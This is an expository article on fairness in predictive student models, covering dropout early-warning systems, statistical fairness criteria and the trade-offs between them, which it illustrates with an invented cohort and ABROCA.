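# Similarity-Based, Causal and Statistical Fairness in Predicting Student Outcomes

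## Predictive student models and three ways of judging them

A predictive student model uses data about a student to estimate the chance of a later outcome, such as dropping out, failing a course or graduating on time. Schools and universities use these estimates mostly to choose which students get extra help, and sometimes to decide whom to admit. The data reflect unequal schooling and unequal treatment, so a model may serve some groups of students worse than others. Computer scientists have proposed more than twenty mathematical definitions of a fair prediction. Most belong to one of three families, which compare groups of students, pairs of similar students, or a student with the same student as they would have been in a different group. A model that is fair by one definition can be unfair by another.

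### From records to a flag

Early-warning systems for dropout are widespread in American schools. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) cites a federal survey in which 52% of respondents had some form of early-warning system by the 2014–15 school year. Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS), which the state's education department launched in 2012, is a good case to follow from start to finish. *Algorithmic Fairness in Education* (Kizilcec and Lee, 2020) divides building and using any such system into three steps: measurement, model learning and action.

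Measurement means choosing an outcome to predict and facts about students that might predict it, then collecting both for past students. DEWS predicted whether a student would graduate within four years of entering high school. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards*, a guide for school staff, lists the main inputs, all from the previous school year: attendance, days lost to suspension or expulsion, changes of school, and results on the state exams in English and mathematics. The model also used the student's school and demographic attributes, including race, gender and family income, for a total of more than 40 features.

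These choices can put a group at a disadvantage before the model is trained. In Kizilcec and Lee's example, poor access to study resources, the pressure of a negative stereotype and biased graders can each lower the college grades of historically disadvantaged students. A model trained to predict grades will learn the resulting gap as if it were a fact about the students. Grades in Advanced Placement courses are a risky input because only some American high schools offer these college-level courses, and students at other schools have no such grades.

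In the model-learning step, an algorithm looks for a relationship between the features and the outcome in the records of earlier students, whose outcomes are known. It then applies that relationship to current students. A DEWS score of 60 meant that 60% of earlier students with very similar data had graduated on time. Developers commonly judge a model by its overall accuracy on students whose records were not used in training, which can hide poor accuracy on a small group. If a model predicts correctly for 60% of students in a group that makes up a twentieth of the school, and for 95% of all other students, its overall accuracy is still about 93%.

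Action is whatever people or software do with the prediction. Wisconsin set a statewide threshold of 78.5 and gave every score a margin of error. It labeled students high risk if their score plus the margin was below 78.5, low risk if their score minus the margin was above 78.5, and moderate risk otherwise. A score of 70 with a margin of 5 meant high risk, while the same score with a margin of 10 meant moderate risk. School counsellors used the categories mainly to sort incoming ninth graders.

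In The Markup's *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023), Black students from Wisconsin describe their shock at learning that a system marked each pupil green, yellow or red twice a year, and they object that it was often wrong. Perdomo and colleagues, using nearly a decade of state data, conclude that it sorted students accurately. The graduation rates are consistent with both views. Nearly 97% of low-risk students graduated on time, compared with 70% of high-risk students. High-risk students were therefore about ten times as likely to miss on-time graduation, but most of them still graduated on time. It is uncertain whether the labels helped anyone graduate, and the state education department took the scores offline in October 2023 while it reconsidered the system.

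Formal definitions of fairness apply almost entirely to the predictions that come out of the learning step. According to Kizilcec and Lee, this is because predictions are easier to evaluate. Anyone with the predictions and the outcomes can count the correct and incorrect predictions, but one has to know the particular school to judge whether a dataset represents the right population or whether a red mark discourages the student who gets it.

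### Notation and the names of the errors

*X* stands for a student's features and *Y* for the outcome, with *Y* = 1 if the student drops out and *Y* = 0 if not. The model uses *X* to compute a risk score *R*, its estimated chance that *Y* = 1. It flags the student (*D* = 1) when *R* reaches a set threshold *t*; otherwise *D* = 0. *G* is the protected attribute, the characteristic by which someone wants to judge the model's fairness.

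*G* is usually a legally protected attribute, such as race, sex, age, religion or disability, but researchers add others when the application requires it. Kizilcec and Lee mention one test of whether software for detecting students' emotions worked equally well in urban and rural schools, and another of whether a tutoring system served slow learners as well as fast ones. They insist that researchers choose *G* before the analysis. American law distinguishes disparate treatment, where a rule uses the protected attribute itself or someone intends to discriminate, from disparate impact, where a neutral rule harms one group more than others. Unfair student models mostly raise the problem of disparate impact, since few builders intend to discriminate.

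The model makes a false flag when it flags a student who would have stayed, and a miss when it fails to flag one who leaves. The rates in the table below are all calculated from the numbers of these two errors and of the two kinds of correct prediction.

| Name | Meaning | In symbols | Other names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | Share of students who will drop out that the model flags | Pr(*D* = 1 given *Y* = 1) | True positive rate, recall, sensitivity |
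| Miss rate | Share of students who will drop out that the model does not flag | Pr(*D* = 0 given *Y* = 1) | False negative rate |
| False-flag rate | Share of students who will not drop out that the model flags all the same | Pr(*D* = 1 given *Y* = 0) | False positive rate |
| Precision | Share of flagged students who do drop out | Pr(*Y* = 1 given *D* = 1) | Positive predictive value |
| Base rate | Share of a group that drops out | Pr(*Y* = 1) | Prevalence |

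The denominators are easy to confuse. The detection rate is the share of dropouts who are flagged, the false-flag rate is the share of staying students who are flagged, and precision is the share of flagged students who drop out. The first two denominators depend on who drops out, so nobody can compute either rate until the outcomes are known. A model that flags only three students, all of whom leave, has perfect precision but may still miss nearly every dropout in the school.

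"Positive" here always means flagged as at risk, but much of the literature uses the word the opposite way. *Fairness Definitions Explained* (Verma and Rubin, 2018) uses the example of loan applicants and treats good credit as the positive class. Similarly, a high DEWS score meant a good chance of graduating. When a paper on students treats predicted success as positive, its "false positive" is a student who was predicted to succeed but dropped out, which is a miss in the terms above. Its true positive rate equals one minus the false-flag rate. A reader who doesn't notice the switch can mistake a finding that a model needlessly flags women for a finding that it fails to flag women who are at risk.

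### Three families of definitions

Verma and Rubin sorted twenty definitions of fairness into statistical, similarity-based and causal ones and tried them on one model, trained on the records of 1,000 German loan applicants. They compared married and divorced men with married and divorced women. The model predicted good credit for 81% of the men and 75% of the women, so they judged that it failed the test of equal rates. Its precision was 73% for men and 74% for women, which they counted as a pass. When they changed only the applicant's gender, the predicted class changed for 8.8% of applicants. They could not test the trained model against the causal definitions, and instead illustrated those with a causal diagram they drew themselves.

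Kizilcec and Lee applied the classification to education, using a model of student dropout as their running example. Statistical definitions require some rate, such as the share of students flagged or the share of dropouts detected, to be equal across groups. Similarity-based definitions require that students who are alike in ways relevant to the task receive similar predictions. A model is fair to a student under a causal definition if the prediction would have been the same had the student's protected attribute been different.

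Borchers (2025), in *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, also describes these three approaches as the primary paradigms for understanding algorithmic bias in education, and notes that the statistical approach is the most common in educational data mining, the field that builds most of these models. Much of its popularity is due to convenience, since statistical rates require only predictions, outcomes and group labels. Similarity-based measures require someone to decide first what makes two students alike, while causal measures require someone to defend an account of what causes what.

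### The test-fairness debate of the 1960s and 1970s

Educational testers had worked out most of the statistical definitions of fairness half a century earlier. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 barred discrimination by publicly funded universities and by larger employers, and critics soon asked whether admission and hiring tests broke the new law. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces the research that followed, most of it between 1966 and 1976.

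*Test Bias* (Cleary, 1966) supplied the first quantitative definition. A test is biased for members of a group if the line that best predicts college grades from test scores for all students together consistently predicts grades that are too high or too low for that group. Cleary compared Black and white students at three integrated colleges. The groups' regression lines did not differ significantly at two of the colleges. They did at the third, where the Scholastic Aptitude Test (SAT) predicted higher grades for Black students than they earned.

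That result clears the test of bias only if the grades are fair. Hutchinson and Mitchell raise the possibility that the SAT was biased and the grades were more so. In 1971, the psychologist Robert Thorndike had objected that the discussion took the outcome measure for granted. He proposed looking at how colleges and employers use a test. Under his proposal, if 50% of one group and 80% of another would succeed, their selection rates should have the same ratio, 50 to 80.

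The same year, Richard Darlington put the competing ideas into a common form. Here ρ(*G*,*R*) is the correlation between group and test score, ρ(*G*,*Y*) the correlation between group and later performance, and ρ(*R*,*Y*) the correlation between score and performance. Each criterion sets how strongly a fair test may correlate with group membership. The third column gives the resulting ρ(*G*,*R*) when ρ(*G*,*Y*) is 0.2 and ρ(*R*,*Y*) is 0.5.

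| Darlington's criterion | Fair value of ρ(*G*,*R*) | In the example | Modern counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Cleary's) | ρ(*G*,*Y*) ÷ ρ(*R*,*Y*) | 0.4 | Sufficiency: a score means the same in each group |
| 2 (Thorndike's) | ρ(*G*,*Y*) | 0.2 | Disputed |
| 3 | ρ(*G*,*Y*) × ρ(*R*,*Y*) | 0.1 | Separation: equal error rates |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | Independence: equal flag rates |

So the same test could count as fair at four different levels of correlation with group membership, depending on the criterion. The first three levels converge only as the test approaches perfect prediction, and Darlington proved that Cleary's criterion and Thorndike's cannot both hold unless prediction is perfect or group and performance are uncorrelated. These criteria match the modern ones exactly only when the variables follow a joint normal distribution. Kizilcec and Lee classify the second criterion under sufficiency,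 but Hutchinson and Mitchell list no modern equivalent for it.

*Bias in Selection*, by Nancy Cole, a researcher at the American College Testing Program, considers selection from the applicant's side. If a test predicts poorly for one group, selecting by predicted performance sets a relatively higher bar for that group. Cole proposed instead that applicants who would succeed should have the same chance of selection whatever their group. Machine-learning researchers reintroduced this rule in 2016 as "equality of opportunity". If being selected corresponds to not being flagged, the rule requires equal false-flag rates, because Cole's "positive" is a successful applicant.

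By 1976, Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick had considered the remaining combinations of error rates, and an issue of the *Journal of Educational Measurement* was devoted to the subject. Work on definitions then nearly stopped. Researchers had several precise criteria but no statistical reason to prefer one, because each expressed a different view of what a selecting institution owes applicants. In 2001, Cole found that some thirty years of research had produced no analysis that could settle whether a test was fair.

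### A public dataset and an invented cohort

Testing any of these definitions on real students requires records that contain both outcomes and protected attributes. Kuzilek, Hlosta and Zdrahal (2017) describe one such dataset, usually known as OULAD, in *Open University Learning Analytics dataset*. When they released it, they knew of only two other open datasets for research on student data. OULAD comes from the Open University, a large British distance-learning institution that requires no previous qualifications. It covers 22 presentations of seven modules (the university's word for courses) in 2013 and 2014, with 32,593 student records and 10,655,280 daily summaries of clicks on the online course materials. Each record gives the student's assessment scores and final result, along with gender, age band, region, previous education, any declared disability and a deprivation band for the student's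 home area. The dataset does not include ethnicity, so researchers cannot use it to study racial fairness.

Kuzilek and colleagues picked modules with a significant number of failing students, so the dataset's failure rates do not describe the university as a whole. To protect privacy, they also grouped ages and deprivation scores into bands and removed outlying records, which cut the data from 38,239 students to 32,593. The removed students, about 15% of the total, probably included many with rare combinations of characteristics, and a fairness audit already has the least evidence about these students.

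OULAD also does not record how well prepared each student would have appeared with equally good schooling, and neither does any university. An invented cohort of 800 students, with 400 in group A and 400 in group B, can include this information. Each group has 100 students at each underlying preparation level of 50, 60, 70 and 80. The recorded score equals underlying preparation in group A but is 10 points lower in group B, because its students had poorer schooling. At each recorded score, the percentage of students who drop out is 90 minus the score.

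The "score model" predicts dropout in this cohort from the recorded score alone. It calculates each student's risk, in percent, as 90 minus the score, and flags every student whose risk is 40% or more.

| Group | Underlying preparation | Students | Recorded score | Risk score | Flagged? | Dropouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 100 | 50 | 40% | Yes | 40 |
| A | 60 | 100 | 60 | 30% | No | 30 |
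| A | 70 | 100 | 70 | 20% | No | 20 |
| A | 80 | 100 | 80 | 10% | No | 10 |
| **A, total** | | **400** | | | **100 flagged** | **100 (25%)** |
| B | 50 | 100 | 40 | 50% | Yes | 50 |
| B | 60 | 100 | 50 | 40% | Yes | 40 |
| B | 70 | 100 | 60 | 30% | No | 30 |
| B | 80 | 100 | 70 | 20% | No | 20 |
| **B, total** | | **400** | | | **200 flagged** | **140 (35%)** |

Poorer schooling lowers scores in group B by ten points, and students with lower scores do leave more often, so a student in group B is more likely to drop out than an equally prepared student in group A. The model's risk scores are therefore exactly right for both groups. For example, of every 100 students in either group with a predicted risk of 40%, 40 leave. The match would be less exact in real data, because among 100 students who each had a 40% chance of dropping out, random variation alone could easily produce anywhere from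 30 to 50 dropouts.

In Group A, the model flags 100 students, of whom 40 drop out and 60 do not. It leaves 300 unflagged, of whom 60 drop out and 240 do not. The model detects 40 of the group's 100 dropouts, so its detection rate is 40% and its miss rate is 60%. It wrongly flags 60 of the 300 students who stay, a false-flag rate of 20%. Its precision is 40%, because 40 of the 100 students it flags drop out.

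## Equal rates across groups: independence, separation and sufficiency

In group B, the score model flags 200 students, of whom 90 drop out and 110 stay. Its detection rate is 90 out of the group's 140 dropouts, or 64%, and its false-flag rate is 110 out of the 260 students who stay, or 42%. Both rates are well above those in group A.

| Rate | Group A | Group B | Criterion that requires equality |
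|---|---|---|---|
| Share of students flagged | 25% | 50% | Independence |
| Detection rate | 40% | 64% | Separation |
| False-flag rate | 20% | 42% | Separation |
| Precision | 40% | 45% | Sufficiency |

The model fails all three criteria. Kizilcec and Lee treat them as the foundation of the statistical family because many of its other definitions derive from one of them. Rates in real groups almost never match exactly, so researchers usually report the size of the gap. *Auditing the Imputation Effect on Fairness of Predictive Analytics in Higher Education* (Anahideh, Nezami and colleagues, 2021) compares each racial group with all other students and subtracts one rate from the other.

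Which group is worse off depends on what happens to flagged students. If they get a tutor, group A is worse off, because the model misses 60% of its dropouts. If teachers expect less of them, the 110 students in group B who were flagged needlessly have the stronger complaint.

### Independence

Independence requires the model to flag the same share of each group:

Pr(*D* = 1 given *G* = A) = Pr(*D* = 1 given *G* = B)

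Independence is also called demographic parity or statistical parity. Kizilcec and Lee connect it with the long-term goal of students from all groups staying in school at equal rates. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) considers it well suited to hiring and admissions, where the law or an institution's policy may call for selecting groups in equal proportion.

Another reason to adopt independence is distrust of the outcome data. Dunkelau and Duong (2022), in *Towards Equalised Odds as Fairness Metric in Academic Performance Prediction*, link independence to the worldview "we're all equal". On this view, the groups do not differ in the quality the model is meant to predict, and any measured gap comes from discrimination or faulty measurement. Someone who believes this will not want to judge a model by the recorded outcomes, and independence is the only one of the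 three criteria that does not use them.

When the recorded outcomes are accurate, enforcing independence can introduce errors. A perfect predictor would flag exactly the 100 students in group A and the 140 in group B who go on to drop out, which is 25% of group A and 35% of group B. Because these rates differ, the predictor violates independence. To satisfy it, the predictor would have to miss 40 students in group B who will drop out, flag 40 in group A who won't, or do some of each. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) rejects independence partly for this reason.

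They also object that the criterion permits carelessness. Suppose a model flagged the 100 lowest scorers in group A and 100 students picked at random from group B. It would flag 25% of each group and so satisfy independence, but would detect 40% of the dropouts in group A and only about 25% in group B. Hardt and colleagues point out that something similar can happen without ill intent when developers have little training data on one group.

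### Separation

Separation compares students who turn out the same way. Among those who drop out, the model must flag the same share of each group, and likewise among those who stay:

Pr(*D* = 1 given *Y* = 1, *G* = A) = Pr(*D* = 1 given *Y* = 1, *G* = B)

Pr(*D* = 1 given *Y* = 0, *G* = A) = Pr(*D* = 1 given *Y* = 0, *G* = B)

Separation requires the detection rate and the false-flag rate to each be equal across groups. Hardt and colleagues call this "equalized odds", and Chouldechova calls it "error rate balance". A perfect predictor always satisfies it, because its detection rate is 100% and its false-flag rate is zero in every group.

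Separation reflects the belief that a model should make its mistakes equally often in each group. Kizilcec and Lee explain why both the false-flag rate and the detection rate matter. Teachers may expect less of flagged students and so depress their performance, in which case a higher false-flag rate for women harms women who were doing well. If the flag brings help, a lower detection rate for women means struggling women get less help than struggling men.

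Hardt and colleagues also define a weaker criterion, "equal opportunity", which revives Cole's rule for applicants who would succeed. In a dropout model where being flagged is a burden, it means equal false-flag rates across groups. If the flag is instead an offer of help, future dropouts have the claim to it, so the natural counterpart is equal detection rates.

Dunkelau and Duong avoid the choice by arguing that at-risk students are better off flagged and other students are better off not flagged, so a correct prediction is the favorable result for every student. This is a good reason to look at both error rates. Their other argument for separation is that outcome data in education are reliable enough to use, because a student's final average follows from grades already given, whether or not the graders were biased. This shows that a model can predict the record, but it gives no reason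 to accept the record as fair. Dunkelau and Duong themselves say that a model with equal error rates may leave biased grading uncorrected.

### Sufficiency and calibration

Sufficiency compares students who receive the same prediction. Among flagged students, the same share of each group must drop out:

Pr(*Y* = 1 given *D* = 1, *G* = A) = Pr(*Y* = 1 given *D* = 1, *G* = B)

Equal precision is also known as predictive parity. Full sufficiency also requires unflagged students to drop out at the same rate in each group. The score model fails this requirement too, since 20% of its unflagged students drop out in group A and 25% in group B.

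Calibration is the version of sufficiency for risk scores. It requires that, of the students who receive a given score *r*, the same share drop out in each group. A stricter form requires that share to equal *r*. The aim is for a prediction to mean the same thing whoever receives it. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, observe that without calibration, the person using the scores has an incentive to treat members of the two groups differently. If a counsellor knew that only 30% of one group's students with a score of 40% dropped out, they would start to discount that group's scores.

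The score model's risk scores are perfectly calibrated, yet its flags have a precision of 40% in group A and 45% in group B. Every flagged student in group A has a risk of exactly 40%. In group B, half have a risk of 40% and half have a risk of 50%, for an average of 45%. Chouldechova notes that a calibrated score can fail predictive parity at a particular threshold, because the groups may have different mixtures of scores above it.

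A plainly unfair model can also satisfy sufficiency. In Kizilcec and Lee's example, 25% of men and 50% of women drop out. The model flags every man. It also flags a few women, chosen so that 25% of them drop out, which makes its precision 25% for both groups. If flagged students get help, all the men get it, but nearly all the women who need it do not. The flagged women are also less likely to drop out than the unflagged women.

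Calibration can be abused in a similar way. Suppose a model does not use students' individual records and gives everyone in group A a score of 25% and everyone in group B a score of 35%. If these scores match the groups' actual rates, the model is calibrated, but a threshold of 30% would flag all of group B and nobody in group A.

### Different thresholds for different groups

Developers can change these rates without retraining a model. Hardt and colleagues showed how to take an existing score and choose a separate threshold for each group. In the table, group A's threshold stays at 40% while group B's varies. Each cell gives the rate for group A, then for group B.

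| Threshold, A / B | Flagged | Detection rate | False-flag rate | Precision | Criterion met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% / 40% | 25% / 50% | 40% / 64% | 20% / 42% | 40% / 45% | None |
| 40% / 50% | 25% / 25% | 40% / 36% | 20% / 19% | 40% / 50% | Independence |
| 40% / 30% | 25% / 75% | 40% / 86% | 20% / 69% | 40% / 40% | Sufficiency |

Raising group B's threshold to 50% achieves independence and comes close to separation, but doubles the gap in precision. Lowering it to 30% satisfies sufficiency by equalizing precision and the dropout rate among unflagged students, but the model then flags three-quarters of group B, and the gaps in error rates become very large.

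Separation requires both the detection rate and the false-flag rate to match across groups. When scores vary continuously, one threshold per group is generally enough to equalize one of these rates, but Hardt and colleagues found that matching both exactly usually requires some randomness. With group B's threshold at 50%, its detection rate is 35.7% and its false-flag rate is 19.2%. To match these rates in group A, the school could use lotteries to flag about 85 of the 100 students whose risk is 40% and about 8 of the 300 lower-risk students.

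That makes predictions worse for group A without improving them for group B. It is necessary because the recorded score distinguishes leavers from stayers slightly less well in group B, and a model that satisfies separation can perform only as well as it does for the group that is hardest to predict. Hardt and colleagues see this as an advantage because it gives developers a reason to collect better data on that group, but it may not be one for a school that has to use the model this year.

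Group-specific thresholds also require the school to use the protected attribute when it makes the decision, which Dunkelau and Duong warn may not be legal everywhere. These thresholds treat two students with the same risk differently because of their group, which conflicts with similarity-based fairness.

### Why the criteria conflict

Chouldechova found an equation that explains why one adjustment undoes another. Take a group of *N* students with base rate *p*. It has *pN* dropouts, and the model flags a share of them equal to the detection rate, so:

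correct flags = detection rate × *pN*

For every correct flag there are (1 − precision) ÷ precision false ones. At a precision of 40%, for example, there are 1.5 false flags for each correct one. Multiplying gives the number of false flags, and dividing by the (1 − *p*)*N* students who stay gives the false-flag rate:

false-flag rate = [*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − precision) ÷ precision] × detection rate

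For group A this is 1/3 × 1.5 × 0.4 = 20%, as in the first table. The equation holds for any model and any group because it follows from the definitions of the rates alone.

Suppose a better model has 50% precision and detects 60% of dropouts in both groups. In group A it would flag 60 of the 100 dropouts and 60 of the 300 students who stay, a false-flag rate of 20%. In group B it would flag 84 of the 140 dropouts and 84 of the 260 who stay, a rate of about 32%. Because precision and detection are equal, the difference in base rates makes the false-flag rates differ. They could be equal only if one of the other factors were zero, which would require a model that never makes a false flag or never detects anyone.

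Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for risk scores. They consider three conditions:

- The score is calibrated within each group.
- Students who drop out have the same average score in each group.
- Students who stay have the same average score in each group.

They proved that no method of assigning scores can satisfy all three unless every outcome can be predicted perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

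The proof is short. Let *y* be the average score of students who drop out and *x* the average score of those who stay, and suppose that both are the same in the two groups. If the score is calibrated, the average score over a whole group must equal its base rate, so (1 − *p*)*x* + *py* = *p*. This rearranges to:

*x* = [*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)] × (1 − *y*)

In group A, *x* must be 0.33 times (1 − *y*), and in group B it must be 0.54 times (1 − *y*). Both can be true only if *y* = 1 and *x* = 0, which means that every dropout has a score of 100% and every other student a score of zero. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be the same and other solutions would exist. The simplest is to give every student the base rate as a score, which meets all three fairness conditions but is useless for telling which students are more likely to drop out.

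The score model is calibrated and imperfect, so it has to break at least one of the other two conditions, and it breaks both. Dropouts have an average score of 30% in group A and 39% in group B, and students who stay average 23% and 33%. Requiring only approximate fairness doesn't help much. Kleinberg and colleagues showed that the three conditions can nearly hold only when prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal.

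Independence also conflicts with the other two criteria. A calibrated score must average 25% in group A and 35% in group B, the groups' dropout rates, whereas independence requires equal averages. A flag that satisfies separation will fall on a larger share of students in the group with the higher dropout rate, unless it is no more likely to fall on dropouts than on other students.

### Whether unequal error rates are unfair

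These theorems grew out of a dispute about COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to score a defendant's risk of rearrest. In 2016, the news organization ProPublica called COMPAS biased because, among defendants in a Florida county who were not rearrested, it had rated 44.9% of Black defendants as higher risk but only 23.5% of white defendants. Defenders replied that the scores were calibrated. Since 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants were rearrested, an imperfect tool could hardly have had both calibrated scores and equal error rates. Many researchers concluded that some unfairness is unavoidable, but several philosophers have answered that unequal error rates are not unfair in themselves.

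*Fairness in machine learning* (Long, 2020) uses the example of a teacher who grades two sections of a course. The first section has 20 papers that deserve an A and 10 that deserve a B, and the second has 10 and 20. The teacher is equally fallible with both, and 80% of the Bs given in each section are correct. In the first section, the teacher gives 10 Bs, of which 2 are wrong, so 2 of the 20 students who deserve an A (10%) get a B. In the second, the teacher gives 20 Bs, of which 4 are wrong, so 4 of the 10 students who deserve an A (40%) get a B.

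A student in the second section who wrongly got a B can complain about the mistake. Long denies that the student can also complain of unfairness to the section, because the same teacher would have graded the same paper with the same rubric in the other section. Long argues that members of a group have no complaint about how the procedure treats their group if being in it gives them no reason to wish they were in the other one.

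Long proposes asking instead whether the threshold reflects the harm done by each kind of error. If a needless flag does harm *c* and a miss does harm *m*, a school should flag a student when the risk exceeds *c* ÷ (*c* + *m*). The score model's threshold of 40% is right if a miss is 1.5 times as bad as a needless flag. If a miss does more harm to students in group B, perhaps because they have less support at home, their threshold should be lower, whatever the groups' base rates.

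Equalizing false-flag rates can require the opposite. Long imagines using COMPAS to give money to people at high risk, in which case equal rates would require a stricter standard for Black recipients. The same happens in the example cohort if flagged students receive tutoring. Raising group B's threshold to 50% takes tutoring from 100 students with a 40% chance of dropping out, while group A students with the same chance keep theirs. This seems to me the most serious problem with applying separation to student support.

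A group with many dropouts can have a low false-flag rate if its records make it especially easy to tell leavers from stayers. Long's claim that the group with the higher base rate must always have the higher false-flag rate is therefore too strong.

A gap can arise even when base rates don't differ. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, imagines people who each receive a coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads and are then randomly assigned to one of two rooms. An algorithm reads each label and predicts heads if the chance is above 50%.

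| | First room | Second room |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 with a 75% chance of heads, 8 with 12.5% | 10 with a 60% chance, 10 with 40% |
| People whose coin lands heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Predicted heads | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Tails wrongly predicted as heads | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Heads wrongly predicted as tails | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Correct among predicted heads | 9 of 12 | 6 of 10 |

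The base rates are equal and nobody could predict better, yet the algorithm violates independence, separation and predictive parity. It makes more mistakes in the second room only because the coins there are closer to 50/50. Hedden tests eleven statistical criteria in this way, and only calibration within groups passes. Hedden concludes that none of the other ten is necessary for fairness, though violating one may still be evidence that something is wrong.

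One reply is that students are unlike people with coins. According to a summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, *People are not coins* accepts that the criteria are not necessary for every system but holds that Hedden's argument does not carry over to most automated systems in use today. A coin has one true bias, printed on its label, whereas a student's 40% risk is the dropout rate among students with the same recorded score, and a model that also used attendance would give many of them a different number. Hedden also grants that rooms, unlike race or gender, have no history of oppression and do not influence anyone's features.

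Several replies in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* focus on that influence. Grant argues that disadvantaged people often have fewer of the features that predict success, so those who would succeed have trouble showing it. Group B's students are in this position because poorer schooling lowered their scores, and those who will stay in school are twice as likely to be flagged as their counterparts in group A. Lazar and Stone consider a model unfair if it predicts less accurately for a disadvantaged group and developers could improve its accuracy for that group without an unreasonable loss to others. Unlike strict separation, their standard gives no reason to make predictions worse for group A.

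Babic and Johnson King compare the ratio of false flags to misses across groups, as a sign of whether the user cares equally about each group. The score model makes 60 false flags and 60 misses in group A, but 110 false flags and 50 misses in group B. Hellman regards such a difference as only suggestive, because the ratio also depends on the base rate. The cohort supports this, because the ratios differ even though the school applies the same threshold, and so the same weighting of errors, to everyone.

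Other critics question the special status of calibration. Hu points out that unless a score is perfectly accurate, one that is calibrated for one pair of groups, such as men and women, will be miscalibrated for some other group its subjects belong to. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, argues that in ordinary settings such as hiring, nobody thinks a lack of calibration amounts to unfair bias. Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, propose a weaker requirement, Spanning, which is compatible with separation even when base rates differ and prediction is imperfect.

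The objection refutes the claim that unequal error rates are always unfair, but it leaves open whether a particular gap has an unfair cause. Hardt and colleagues proved that statistical tests cannot always settle that question. They constructed two situations. In one, the best score relies partly on a stand-in for group membership, such as the language a person speaks at home. In the other, it relies only on something that directly affects the outcome, such as income when the outcome is loan repayment. Only the first looks like profiling, but the scores, outcomes and groups have the same joint distribution in both, so any test that uses only those three must give the same result for both scores. Even the values of all the features would not distinguish the two situations without knowledge of what the features mean or assumptions about what causes what.

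## Comparing groups at every threshold: ABROCA, MADD and statistical power

A model's error rates depend on the threshold. The table gives the score model's rates in the example cohort at every threshold where they change.

| Flag students at or above | Group A: false-flag rate | Group A: detection rate | Group B: false-flag rate | Group B: detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 0% | 19% | 36% |
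| 40% | 20% | 40% | 42% | 64% |
| 30% | 43% | 70% | 69% | 86% |
| 20% | 70% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The gap in detection rates shrinks from 36 percentage points to 10 as the threshold falls from 50% to 20%, so an auditor could make the model look more or less fair just by choosing the threshold.

A predictive model often has no single threshold to audit. In *Evaluating the Fairness of Predictive Student Models Through Slicing Analysis*, Gardner, Brooks and Baker (2019) point out that developers often evaluate a model before anyone knows how a school will use it, and that different kinds of help call for different thresholds. A school can email a reminder to every student with even a modest risk because emails cost almost nothing, but it will want few false flags if it has only ten places for personal tutoring. Gardner and colleagues therefore looked for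 a fairness measure that covers all thresholds at once.

### ROC curves and AUC

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a model's detection rate against its false-flag rate as the threshold varies. The curve starts in the bottom left corner, where the threshold is so high that the model flags nobody and both rates are zero. As the threshold falls, the model flags more dropouts and more students who stay, until it flags everyone and the curve reaches the top right corner. Random guessing flags both kinds of student at the same rate, which gives a diagonal line. A perfect model's curve runs straight up the left side and then along the top.

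The area under the curve (AUC) is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect model. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen dropout has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen student who stays, with ties counting as half. Pairing each of group A's 100 dropouts with each of its 300 staying students gives 30,000 pairs. The dropout has the higher score in 16,500 of them, and the scores tie in 7,000, so the AUC is (16,500 + 3,500) ÷ 30,000, or 0.667. The same calculation for group B gives 23,200 ÷ 36,400, or 0.637.

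AUC therefore measures how well a model ranks students. Only the order of the scores matters, not their size.

### ABROCA

Gardner and colleagues object to the simplest comparison of two groups, subtracting one AUC from the other, because differences can cancel out when the ROC curves cross. In a hypothetical school, half of one group's future dropouts have stopped attending. The model gives them the highest scores but cannot distinguish the remaining dropouts from the students who stay. In a second group, half of the students who stay have excellent records. The model gives them the lowest scores but cannot distinguish the others who stay from the dropouts. The AUC is 0.75 in both groups. Yet with a high threshold, the school could flag half of the first group's dropouts without flagging anyone who stays, which it could not do in the second group.

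Gardner and colleagues proposed measuring the area between the two curves instead, and called it the Absolute Between-ROC Area (ABROCA):

ABROCA = ∫₀¹ |ROC_A(*x*) − ROC_B(*x*)| d*x*

Here ROC_A(*x*) is the detection rate in group A when its false-flag rate is *x*. The formula takes the absolute difference at each point, so an advantage for one group at one end of the curve cannot offset an advantage for the other group elsewhere. In the school with the crossing curves, the difference in AUC is zero, but ABROCA is 0.17. An auditor who knows roughly how a school will use the model can restrict the integral to the relevant part of the curve.

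ABROCA is zero when the curves coincide. Its practical maximum is about 0.5, because both curves normally lie above the diagonal. Gardner and colleagues give the practical range as 0.5 to 1, but that is the usual range of AUC, and none of their models has an average ABROCA above 0.04. In the example cohort, group A's curve lies above group B's everywhere between the corners, so ABROCA equals the difference in AUC, 0.029.

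The ABROCA is small even though the model's detection rates differ by 24 percentage points at the school's threshold, because ABROCA compares the groups at equal false-flag rates, which they reach at different thresholds. Both error rates nearly match when the threshold is 40% for group A and 50% for group B, but the school uses 40% for everyone.

*ABROCA Distributions For Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (Borchers and Baker, 2024) classifies ABROCA as a measure of separation. This is right if each group can have its own threshold. When ABROCA is zero, a school can equalize both error rates by choosing a suitable threshold for each group, but a single threshold for both groups may still produce very unequal rates. Similarly, Gardner and colleagues describe the points where two groups' ROC curves cross as thresholds at which a model achieves equalized odds, but this is true only if both groups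 reach the crossing point at the same threshold.

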